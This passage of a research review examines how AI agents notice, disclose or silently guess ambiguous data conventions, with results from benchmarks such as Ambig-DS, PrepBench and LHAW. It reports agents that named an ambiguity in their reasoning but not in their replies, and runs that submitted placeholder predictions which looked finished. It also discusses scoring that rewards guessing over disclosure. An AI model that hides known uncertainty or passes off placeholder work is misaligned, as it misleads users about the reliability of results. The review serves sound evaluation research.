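Ten independent choices with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. The agent can compute the results for all of them in about ten seconds if each takes a hundredth of a second, but needs about 17 hours if each takes a minute. Twenty such choices give more than a million readings.

Starting from the likeliest reading and changing one convention at a time takes 11 runs instead of 1,024, but it can miss changes that affect the result only in combination. With the pending order, if the starting reading counts only completed orders and treats a missing amount as 0, changing either convention alone leaves the total the same, but changing both raises it to 150. Matching results across the 11 runs therefore don't prove that an ambiguity is harmless, although any difference proves that it is material.

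The agent can save time more safely by looking at what the computation uses. The encoding of customers' names cannot affect a quarterly total, so the agent can leave it out. If five of the ten choices affect only one figure and the other five affect only another, the agent can test the two groups separately, with 32 runs for each and 64 altogether.

When the result is a sum, a program can avoid much more computation. Liang and colleagues took under 0.6 seconds to count how many combinations gave each total in a problem with 2²⁵⁷ combinations, a number with 78 digits. This was possible because many combinations reach the same total, so a program can go through the records one at a time and update the count for each total instead of running every combination separately.

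Some questions have no such shortcut. For certain kinds of rules and queries, finding consistent answers is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large database. This worst-case result matters little for a spreadsheet with ten ambiguous columns, but it matters more when thousands of rows each have their own ambiguity.

An agent that can't run every combination of choices has to select which ones to run. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents reanalyse 324 finance papers. The agents listed a median of 26 choices per paper, which would give 67 million combinations even if each choice had only two options. A separate agent rated every option and rejected 21% as invalid. It then picked the four to eight choices it judged most consequential, which left a median of 192 combinations. It made this selection before any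 agent ran the alternatives, so the results could not influence it.

On average, 25% of the combinations supported the paper's main finding, and for 16% of the findings a single choice was decisive. Most of these choices concerned statistical methods and samples, not how to read values. The agents also reproduced only 42% of the original estimates, so their own mistakes or different data may explain some of the disagreement. The more serious limitation for data cleaning is that an agent had to judge which choices were likely to matter, and the materiality test is supposed to replace that judgement. The roughly 20 choices it held fixed could still have changed the result.

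### Conventions missing from the list

An answer that is the same under every reading on the agent's list is certain only if the list includes the correct reading. For example, an agent might test both date orders and get third-quarter sales of 400 either way. If one of the amounts is in euros and the agent never considered currency, 400 is wrong under both date orders, and the agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

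Models often miss interpretations. Liang and colleagues gave two models 155 questions about databases, some of them ambiguous, and allowed each model up to four queries per question. Of 208 distinct correct results, one model's queries missed 67 and the other's missed 62, or about three in ten. Yin and colleagues' system missed that the "experience" needed for a job could mean either the minimum or the preferred number of years. These failures involved ambiguous requests, and models may do better or worse at listing possible conventions for dates and units.

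A standard checklist would help with familiar conventions, but it would be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) examined 207 analyses that AI agents made of the same dataset. A checklist of 21 kinds of decision, drawn up for those analyses, did not cover 33% of the 1,120 decisions the agents made.

Running several agents independently can add to the list of readings. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets and found that agents with the same data and hypothesis reached opposite conclusions. The disagreement remained after another agent excluded a third of the runs for invalid methods. But independent agents can make the same mistake, as all six runs did with one dataset in the mouse study. Similarly, every agent that loads ambiguous dates with pandas' default settings will read them as month-first.

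Yin and colleagues took a more direct approach and told a second agent to find an alternative. Accepting all of its suggestions raised recall (the share of correct results that the system found) from 72% to 83%, but lowered precision (the share of its results that were correct) from 86% to 71%. In data cleaning, many of the extra suggestions will do no harm, because the agent can check them against the file and discard any that don't change the answer. The rest could make the agent flag too often.

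### Files without a fixed question

Often the user asks for a clean file rather than a total, so the agent has no computation to repeat. It could compare the files, but then every ambiguous date would count as material, because each date convention produces a different table. If it tests only quarterly totals, it will miss ambiguities that affect which invoices are overdue.

Even if the question stays the same, new data can make readings that agreed give different results. The third-quarter total becomes uncertain if the supplier sends an invoice dated 07/04/2026, which could mean 4 July or 7 April. Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of database queries that gave identical results and swapped two values in one column. Afterwards, the two queries in 424 pairs (35%) gave different results. The swaps were artificial, so this doesn't show how often real corrections would have the same effect,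 but it suggests that an agent should repeat the test when the file changes.

The agent can try a few likely questions, such as monthly totals and days overdue, and record which ones it tested. It can also keep both readings in the clean file. Imieliński and Lipski describe a *conditional table*, which has an extra column stating when each row is true. The invoice for 200 would take up two rows:

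| Amount | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 April 2026 | Supplier writes the month first |
| 200 | 4 March 2026 | Supplier writes the day first |

A program that can process the condition can compute any later result under both readings, but one that ignores it will count the invoice twice. In ordinary spreadsheets, two date columns, one for each convention, are safer because the amount appears only once. Ten ambiguous columns would need ten extra columns, rather than a separate file for each of the 1,024 combinations of readings. A colleague with a new question could also rerun the materiality test.

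### When somebody needs one answer

A set of results may be too wide to be useful. For example, a report that the adults in a file weigh either 77 or 170 kilograms on average would help few readers. Reporting every result also gives unlikely readings the same prominence as likely ones, unless the agent includes the evidence for each. The agent could shorten the list by dropping readings below some probability, but that brings back the guesswork this approach was meant to avoid.

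Some tasks also require a single action. A payment program can't pay the 200 invoice on two dates, but it can sometimes choose an action that is acceptable under both readings. If payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, the deadline is either 3 April or 3 May, so paying on 3 April is on time in both cases. At an interest rate of 5% a year, paying 30 days early would cost the company about 0.82.

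## Do agents notice the ambiguity, and does a question help?

Every response except silent guessing requires the agent to notice the ambiguity. If agents usually miss ambiguities, it matters less which of those responses is best.

Researchers can't directly observe whether an agent notices an ambiguity, so they look for signs in its written reasoning, its questions and its final reply. An agent may mention an ambiguity in one of these places but not the others.

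### Two columns without labels

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took clear tasks from data-science competitions and made an ambiguous copy of each. In 51 tasks they hid which column the agent should predict, and in another 61 they hid the metric used to score the predictions. They ran five models as coding agents: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4.

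One task is to forecast hourly bicycle rentals, which the original data lists in a column named `count`. In the ambiguous copy, this column became `val_1`, and a new column, `val_2`, held the same values assigned to different rows. The weather columns got names like `f_01`, and the request was only to predict "the value". Stoisser and colleagues tried to make the false column as easy to predict as the real one, and then tested six ways of telling the two columns apart. Some of these used language models, and none was reliably better than chance.

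The agents could therefore only guess, and they chose the wrong target in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of the ambiguous tasks. A coin toss would be wrong about half the time, so these figures are weak evidence of which model understood the tasks best. More importantly, no agent flagged the ambiguity in any of these cases, by the study's main count, and each submitted a valid file that looked finished.

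On the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash treated `val_1` and `val_2` as the numbers of casual and registered riders, two columns in the original dataset, and predicted their sum. This guess from general knowledge was plausible but wrong, and the score fell from 0.937 on the clear task to 0.692.

Three of the five models often noticed the ambiguity in their reasoning but didn't report it to the user. Stoisser and colleagues checked the agents' reasoning and found that Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the ambiguity in 64% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. The other two models did so in 2% or less. The final replies often named the chosen column, but a user who reads "I predicted `val_1`" doesn't learn that `val_2` was just as plausible. The replies invited the user to change the column in at most 4% of runs.

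The agents noticed the ambiguity much less often when the metric was unclear. Stoisser and colleagues replaced the metric's description with a phrase about "a standard evaluation procedure". No model's reasoning explicitly mentioned that the metric was missing, and only Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it, in 9% of runs. Between 16% and 62% of runs failed silently, because the agent optimised for the wrong metric or submitted a placeholder, such as the same prediction for every row.

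Anyone who opens the file can see two competing columns, but they can't see a missing formula. An ambiguous date is probably more like the missing formula, because 04/03/2026 looks complete and has no competing value beside it.

### What one question recovered

In a third condition, agents could look through the files and then either ask one question of up to 50 words or write NONE. Another model, which knew the answer, replied truthfully but only to what the agent had literally asked. The table shows the results for the tasks with an unclear target, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

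| Model | Score, clear task | Score, ambiguous | Score, ambiguous with a question | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

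Asking one question recovered 60% to 89% of the lost score. When the metric was unclear, the losses were smaller, from 0.04 to 0.09, and asking a question recovered nearly all of them.

Agents also had to ask the right question. GPT-5.4 asked something in 94% of the tasks with an unclear target but chose the wrong target in 24%. In most of those cases, it must have asked about something other than the target or failed to use the answer.

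These gains came with a permissive prompt, which told the agent that it could ask. Stoisser and colleagues also tried a conservative prompt, which told the agent to ask only if the request and data could not settle the matter and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell below shows how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, then how often it asked on clear ones, so an ideal agent would score 100 / 0.

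| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

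With the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task, so its questions don't show that it noticed any ambiguity. It asked about style on 88% of the clear tasks in the target set. With the conservative prompt, most models did reasonably well when the target was unclear, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was reliable on both kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt came fairly close, asking on 94% and 70% of the ambiguous tasks and on none of the clear ones.

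Unnecessary questions matter more in practice than in this test, where half the tasks were ambiguous. With the permissive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 98% of ambiguous files and 51% of clear ones. If one file in 20 had a material ambiguity, an agent with those rates would ask about 53 questions per 100 files, and only five of them would concern an ambiguous file.

### Questions about data preparation

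The PrepBench tasks are closer to ordinary data cleaning, although their ambiguities are still in the request. Xu and colleagues let ten models question a simulated user before writing any code. The simulated user had a list of each request's ambiguities and their resolutions, and it refused requests for the finished table or the full solution. An agent's total number of questions was capped at two and a half times the number of listed ambiguities, but the agent didn't know how many ambiguities there were.

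The largest class of ambiguity, 48.5% of the total, involves rules that don't settle every case. If fragile items cost $5 to ship and orders of "$100+" cost $3, a fragile $150 order fits both rules and an ordinary $50 order fits neither. About 35% involve undefined concepts, such as whether an "average price" is weighted or which records count as "recent". The other 16.8% concern which data the request refers to. "Sales" could mean an amount or a number of transactions, and a request to combine two tables may not specify which columns to match.

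Agents were best at spotting undefined averages and totals, and worst at noticing when it was unclear which columns to match, because they tended to assume they already knew. This is discouraging for dates and units, where an agent can just as easily assume it knows what a column means.

Rewriting the requests to remove the ambiguity raised accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model. Letting the models ask questions about the original requests raised it by only 4 to 28 points. GPT-5.1-Codex was right on about 30% of tasks with the original requests, 54.9% when it could ask questions, and 85.3% with the rewritten requests.

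The last figure probably overstates how well GPT-5.1-Codex does, because Xu and colleagues used the same model to check that the rewritten requests were clear. They revised some of the requests for which it produced the wrong output. But the other nine models also gained at least 27 points, so the check can't explain most of the effect.

To measure how well an agent asks, Xu and colleagues use an F1 score. Let *A* be the number of ambiguities on the list, *k* the number of questions the agent asks, and *M* the number of listed ambiguities that its questions cover. Precision is *M*/*k*, recall is *M*/*A*, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

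F1 = 2*M* / (*k* + *A*)

Suppose a request has six ambiguities and the agent asks ten questions that cover four of them. Its precision is 40%, its recall 67% and its F1 50%. The best model's F1 was 51.4% and the worst model's was 34.5%. An agent that covered all six ambiguities would score 57% even if it used all 15 of its allowed questions, which is higher than the best model's score.

Asking more questions did not reliably improve results. DevStral 2 used over 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the questions matters more than the number, since repeated and irrelevant questions do not resolve the ambiguity.

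This comparison is a little unfair to DevStral 2, which had less to gain because it was right on only 44.1% of tasks even with clear requests. Its questions recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy it had lost to ambiguity, compared with less than half for GPT-5.1-Codex. Its persistence may have helped, although few real users would put up with it.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example of how a poor question wastes the user's time. A user asks for the "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. One model asks for "more context", the user rephrases the request, and the model gives the wrong figure. Another model asks which period the user means and gives the right figure. Similarly, asking "How should I handle the dates?" would probably get a less useful answer than asking how the supplier writes 3 April.

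Reading more of the data didn't always help either. When Xu and colleagues gave the models clear requests and let them scan the full tables for problems such as mixed date formats, GPT-5.1-Codex gained 10 points, several models barely changed, and DevStral 2 and GPT-4o got worse. Weaker models sometimes misunderstood the scan's findings and cleaned too much of the data.

### Vague instructions in longer tasks

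In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, where an early mistake can affect many later steps. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use by removing information, and let agents question a simulated user. Given three attempts at each online-tool task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on all of the originals, 47% of the incomplete versions when it could not ask questions, and 78% when it could.

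How often a model asked a question depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs with online tools and 11% of its software repairs. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of its runs with online tools and none of its software repairs. How a model behaves in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when cleaning a spreadsheet.

Asking more questions did not always help more here either. On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. The prompt's description of the user also affected how many questions models asked. When it described the user as waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points of partial credit. When it described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 and gained 16.7 points.

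Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than missing wording. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the phrase sometimes let them notice that something was missing. This fits the results of Stoisser and colleagues, who replaced the metric with a vague phrase. A date like 04/03/2026 may be harder still, because it doesn't sound vague.

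In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations, on questions with details such as the place, the period or a technical term removed. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. These are the results for the vaguest versions of questions from ResearchQA, the largest of the three question sets.

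| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents did better on another set, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu-8B stated an assumption in 51% of cases. It still almost never asked.

Reports written from the vague questions covered much less of what the user wanted. Tongyi DeepResearch's score on ResearchQA fell from 0.84 to 0.33. But the sources supported the claims about as well as before for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check. Checking the citations would therefore have done little to reveal that a report answered a different question.

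In three of the four types of vague question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that seemed unaware of the ambiguity. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong. The scoring also compared each report with the original, complete question, so an answer earned no credit for letting the reader see and correct the assumption.

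### Wrong values without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice problems in the data, rather than gaps in the request, by making software tools fail while agents were using them. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, across 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool failed once, returning either an error message or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

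Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly. If false alarms were equally common in the runs with wrong values, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the runs without a false alarm.

This test used incorrect values rather than ambiguous ones. Some incorrect values are impossible to detect because nothing else in the task contradicts them, so 58.8% may understate how attentive the agents were. Others are easy to catch, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. An unresolvable date contradicts nothing, so agents might notice it less often.

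Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Telling two of the models to check every tool result made no measurable difference. Kraishan judged noticing by what the agents wrote, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

The results suggest that software could help by raising an error when data are ambiguous. If pandas did this for a column that fits both date orders, as it does for repeated clock times, agents would probably notice the ambiguity far more often.

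### Newer models

Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, but results from October and November 2026 suggest the problem remains. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out some of what they want. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

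Not every case needed a question, so the ideal rate of asking is below 100%. But the questions were often poor. The models asked 609 in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to the user's requirements.

Agents do ask when they can't start without an answer. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for and where to save the results. An ambiguous date doesn't keep an agent from starting.

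If a benchmark checks only the final choice, an agent can score well by guessing and never notice an ambiguity. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which an agent has to work out which item a user means, partly from what the user's camera shows. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs, but in 69 of those successes, the agent chose an item while at least two were still plausible. Checking only the final choice would count all 69 as correct.

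### Users who may not know

The gains from asking in these experiments depend on the user knowing the answer. Stoisser et al. call their figures an upper bound for this reason. Xu et al. and Pu et al. also gave their simulated users the missing information. Assuming the user has this information is less realistic when the ambiguity is in the data.

The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* were less dependable. About 9% of their answers conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one task, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

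Experts can also miss ambiguity in real data. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) examines published conductivity measurements whose units or quantities are unclear. A specialist database had stored a questionable interpretation as a standard number, and researchers who used the database could not see that anyone had interpreted the data. If an agent asked one of these researchers about the unit, they would probably answer confidently from the database.

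*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a climate science case in which the documentation is wrong. The precipitation files from one climate model list a unit that doesn't match the numbers, and nothing in the data shows which unit is right. The correct conversion appears only in a code comment, and the same repository contains two earlier interpretations that contradict each other. A scientist who had only the files could not answer any better than the agent.

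### Tests that use dates

The studies of asking and disclosure above provide little evidence about ambiguous conventions. Stoisser and colleagues altered the data, but the ambiguity they introduced was in the task, and their agents never had to decide what a date or a weight meant. PrepBench leaves out text encodings as well as unresolvable values.

Some other benchmarks use dates, but they don't show whether an agent would flag an ambiguous column. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes ambiguous dates and accepts any valid reading as correct, so a model gets full marks whether it silently reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April or as 4 March. This scoring is fair for a test of date arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the ambiguity.

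*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) comes closer. It tests seven models on reasoning about calendars and clocks, with answer formats that let a model abstain or give both possible answers. But it scores direct answers to problems about time, and an agent that can give both answers to such a problem may still overlook the same ambiguity among 40 columns when the user has asked only for sales figures.

One widely used cleaning benchmark rewards agents for misreading dates. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) examined Rayyan, a table of 1,000 publications with an original and a supposedly clean version. The clean version moves the month to the end in 722 dates, so that 1/1/13 becomes 1/13/01, and an agent that left these dates alone would lose marks. Yet in a sample of 44 records that could be matched to outside sources, the original year was right in 42 and the "clean" year was wrong in 43.

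### An experiment with matched files

A direct test would give agents pairs of files that differ only in whether they contain a clue to the date convention. Changing one date in the four-invoice file is enough to make such a pair. The fourth invoice, for 400, is originally dated 07/08/2026.

| Fourth date | What it shows | What the agent should report for the first two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 07/08/2026 | Nothing about the date order | Either 500 and 500 or 700 and 300, depending on the order |
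| 17/08/2026 | The day comes first | 700 and 300 |
| 07/18/2026 | The month comes first | 500 and 500 |

The fourth invoice falls in the third quarter in every version, so the change affects only the evidence about date order. Two clues that indicate opposite date orders are better than one, because an agent that always reads dates month-first would get the last file right even if it ignored the clue.

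Each file should also come with a request for the annual total, which is 1,400 in every file. The ambiguity is both unresolved and material in only one of the six resulting combinations of file and request. In that one, the agent fails if it gives a single pair of totals without mentioning the date order, and passes if it asks, halts, discloses its assumption or reports both pairs. In the other five, it fails if it asks or warns the user about the date order. The test needs both failure rates for the same reason that Liu and colleagues paired tasks to carry out with tasks to decline.

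A vague caveat shouldn't count as a pass, because an agent could add one to every report. The agent should have to name the date column and the alternative order to pass. Testers should also avoid mentioning ambiguity in the prompt, at least at first, because the prompts in Stoisser and colleagues' study changed the results so much.

With default settings, pandas would raise an error at the date 17/08/2026, while DuckDB would load the same file without any message. Agents notice errors much more often than problems that produce no message, so a test with pandas alone might measure how well they respond to error messages rather than whether they notice the ambiguity. Running the same files through both tools would show how much the error message matters.

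Testing agents on longer files, with the only clue in row 5,000, would help to separate careless reading from a failure to notice, because testers can check from the agent's code whether it ever read that row.

The same design works for other conventions. A column of parcel weights from 5 to 30 could be in pounds or kilograms, and a matched copy could state the unit in a note. A price list could contain byte 164, which may or may not be a euro sign, depending on the file's encoding. The matched copy would add a French product name containing byte 189. The name reads "cœur" in one encoding and "c½ur" in the other, so it identifies the encoding of the whole file.

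The test would need many different files, because repeated runs on one file would mostly show how agents handle that file. With 100 files for each combination, the margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about 10 percentage points. For the 51 tasks in Stoisser and colleagues' target set, it is about 14 points.

The testers could find out whether questions help by varying who answers them. One simulated user would know the supplier's date order, another would say "I don't know", and a third would answer confidently but be wrong one time in five. If the totals improved only with the first user, we could infer little from the large gains in existing studies about files whose authors have left.

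Where the agent's reasoning is visible, the testers should also score it separately from the reply. An agent that considers both date orders but reports only one pair of totals has to learn to disclose the other reading. Telling an agent to disclose its assumptions can't help much if it never considered the second order, so it first has to learn to notice the ambiguity.

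## Can agents be prompted or trained to disclose their assumptions?

An agent may notice an ambiguity and still leave it out of its report because nothing in its instructions or training encouraged it to mention the problem. Prompting can help with disclosure, and perhaps a little with noticing, since an agent that has to list what might be wrong with a file has to look for problems.

### Planning before running any code

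Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this on data preparation. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has 33 task variants in ten families, built on real datasets such as river flows, loan records and food inspections. Some variants contain only a request for the finished data, while others include a hint about a particular hazard. One score measures whether the data are correct, and another measures whether the agent's written answer mentions the hazards.

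Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a hazard that can cause a silent error. A file on the S&P 500 index lists all the member companies for each date in one cell, separated by commas. An agent that kept only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns for one company instead of the whole index. The benchmark tests problems in the data more than unclear requests. Most of its hazards, like this one, are facts that a careful reader could discover, so it does not test unresolvable ambiguity.

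One experiment compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a scaffold, which is software that controls the steps a model works through. The scaffold first has the model write a short plan listing the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. The model then does the task as usual and checks its answer with help from a program that checks file formats. If it finds a problem, it either tries again or refers the problem to a person.

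With the scaffold, Haiku mentioned 90% of hazards, up from 74%. For hazards that the prompt had not hinted at, the share rose from 57% to 74%. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% of all hazards without the scaffold.

Haiku's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning contributed 0.103 of this gain, and more tolerant parsing of answers contributed 0.087. In 22 of 147 runs without the scaffold, Haiku had wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, which the original software rejected. Retrying after a failed check added only 0.011, about 6% of the gain, and tasks on which the scaffold lowered the score subtracted 0.019. Thinking about hazards before starting seems more useful than looking for mistakes afterwards. However, Chen and Arifuzzaman could not measure how much the tolerant parsing had contributed to the rise in caveats, so planning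 may have contributed less to that rise than it appears.

The results also depended heavily on the hazard. Without the scaffold, Sonnet reported the need to convert units in all 19 cases and Haiku in 18 of 19. When the documentation described a different format from the one in the file, Sonnet reported the mismatch in one of 19 cases and Haiku in none of 18. A mismatch of this kind destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. Models may have learned to handle units carefully without learning to question the documentation that describes them.

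DiscRun-Bench detects caveats by searching the answer for keywords. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but an answer can pass by using the right words without the right understanding. In one task, GPT-4o-mini's explanation repeated terms from the documentation, but its code did not follow the policy those terms described. The scaffold's prompts share some words with a few task families, but caveats still rose by at least 0.125 when Chen and Arifuzzaman excluded those families. A keyword search also can't show whether a user could act on the caveat.

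The evidence that planning helps comes from one model, as the scaffold did not help two weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped after a couple of steps without the scaffold and worked aimlessly with it, while GPT-4o-mini filled its memory with tool output before it could submit a clean answer.

For ambiguous conventions, a more specific plan would probably work better. Before writing any code, the agent could list each column it intends to use, the conventions that fit the values, and the evidence for each. An agent that wrote "month-first or day-first, no evidence" beside `invoice_date` would be less likely to overlook the second possibility when it reported the quarterly totals.

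### Why ordinary rewards teach guessing

Habits that a model learned in training can weaken the effect of a prompt. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring therefore affects whether the model learns to guess.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *m*, and flagging the problem instead of answering earns *v*. If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*m* on average. This is more than *v* when

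*p* > (*v* + *m*) / (1 + *m*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*m*) | Reward for a flag (*v*) | Guessing pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.98 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty and flagging earns no reward, guessing always has the higher expected score. In the earlier example, the four invoices had a 0.9 probability of being month-first, so a model would guess their date order under every scheme in the table except the last. That scheme favors guessing only above 98% confidence, the same threshold as in the earlier choice between guessing and asking. Even a substantial penalty for wrong answers can therefore be too small to make an agent flag a material ambiguity.

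*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks encourage models to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, when they don't know the answer to a factual question. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty, so developers who optimise for them will favour the model that guesses.

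Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and give zero for "I don't know". A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few new hallucination tests would have little influence beside the many benchmarks that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the pressure to guess grows when developers train on scores from another model that rates confident, detailed answers higher.

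Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity does not fit their definition of an error. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true but useless, and a grader can't tell that it's useless from the question and answer alone. The formula also treats guessing and flagging as alternatives, but an agent can do both, for example by reporting 500 and 500 and mentioning that the dates might be day-first. A grader that checks only the totals gives this answer the same score with or without the disclosure. Training on that score doesn't reward disclosure, and a preference for short or confident answers would discourage it. This may be part of why some models in Stoisser and colleagues' study mentioned an ambiguity in their reasoning but not in their replies.

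### The "2010 season"

A benchmark that accepts only one of several defensible readings of a task rewards lucky guesses. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in an audit of ELT-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents extract data from various sources, load it into a database and transform it into tables for analysis.

In one task, an agent had to count the matches each football team won in "the 2010 season". Football seasons run across two calendar years, so the phrase could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year 2010. The agent chose 2009/10, and its figures matched the benchmark's answers for only about 40% of the teams. The figures for 2010/11 matched for every team. The agent's only mistake was choosing a different season from the benchmark's creators without disclosing its choice.

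Zanoli and colleagues attributed 32 of the agent's 660 incorrect columns to ambiguous descriptions like this one. They kept these columns in the corrected benchmark because they think agents should be able to handle unclear specifications. This aim is reasonable, but the grader accepts only one set of values. An agent that produced the 2009/10 figures and explained the alternatives would fail, while one that chose 2010/11 without comment would pass. Training on such a task would teach the agent which season the benchmark's creators had in mind, but not how to handle other ambiguous seasons.

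Zanoli and colleagues did fix a similar problem with units. A column described as a country's "GNP growth rate" held percentages, such as 4.41 for Aruba. The agent gave the same rate as a fraction, 0.0441, and the original grader marked all 178 of its values wrong. The revised grader accepts both forms, which is fair for testing the calculation. But anyone who received the table would still need to know whether the rates were percentages or fractions.

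They also removed 30 columns whose official answers seemed to be wrong. They first asked three data engineers to independently work out the values from the task descriptions and source data. On average, each pair of engineers agreed on 58% of the columns, and all three gave different results on six columns. Some of the disagreement may reflect mistakes, but a similar exercise could help developers find real cases in which no single answer deserves full marks.

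### Training models to ask useful questions

Researchers have had some success in training models to ask about ambiguous requests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. The model attempts each request five times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that request. Every attempt earns a score for how closely its final answer matches the correct one, plus a bonus or penalty:

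| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

In the table, asking about an ambiguous request earns 0.6 more than answering it directly, while answering a clear request directly earns only 0.3 more than asking. Considering only this part of the reward, a model does better by asking whenever it thinks the request has more than a one in three chance of being ambiguous.

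The other reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed:

information gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward after weighting. A vague request for "more context", like the one described earlier, adds almost nothing because the reply hardly changes the probability. The researchers froze the copy so that the scoring would not change as the model learned. When they let the model score its own questions instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests and gave worse answers.

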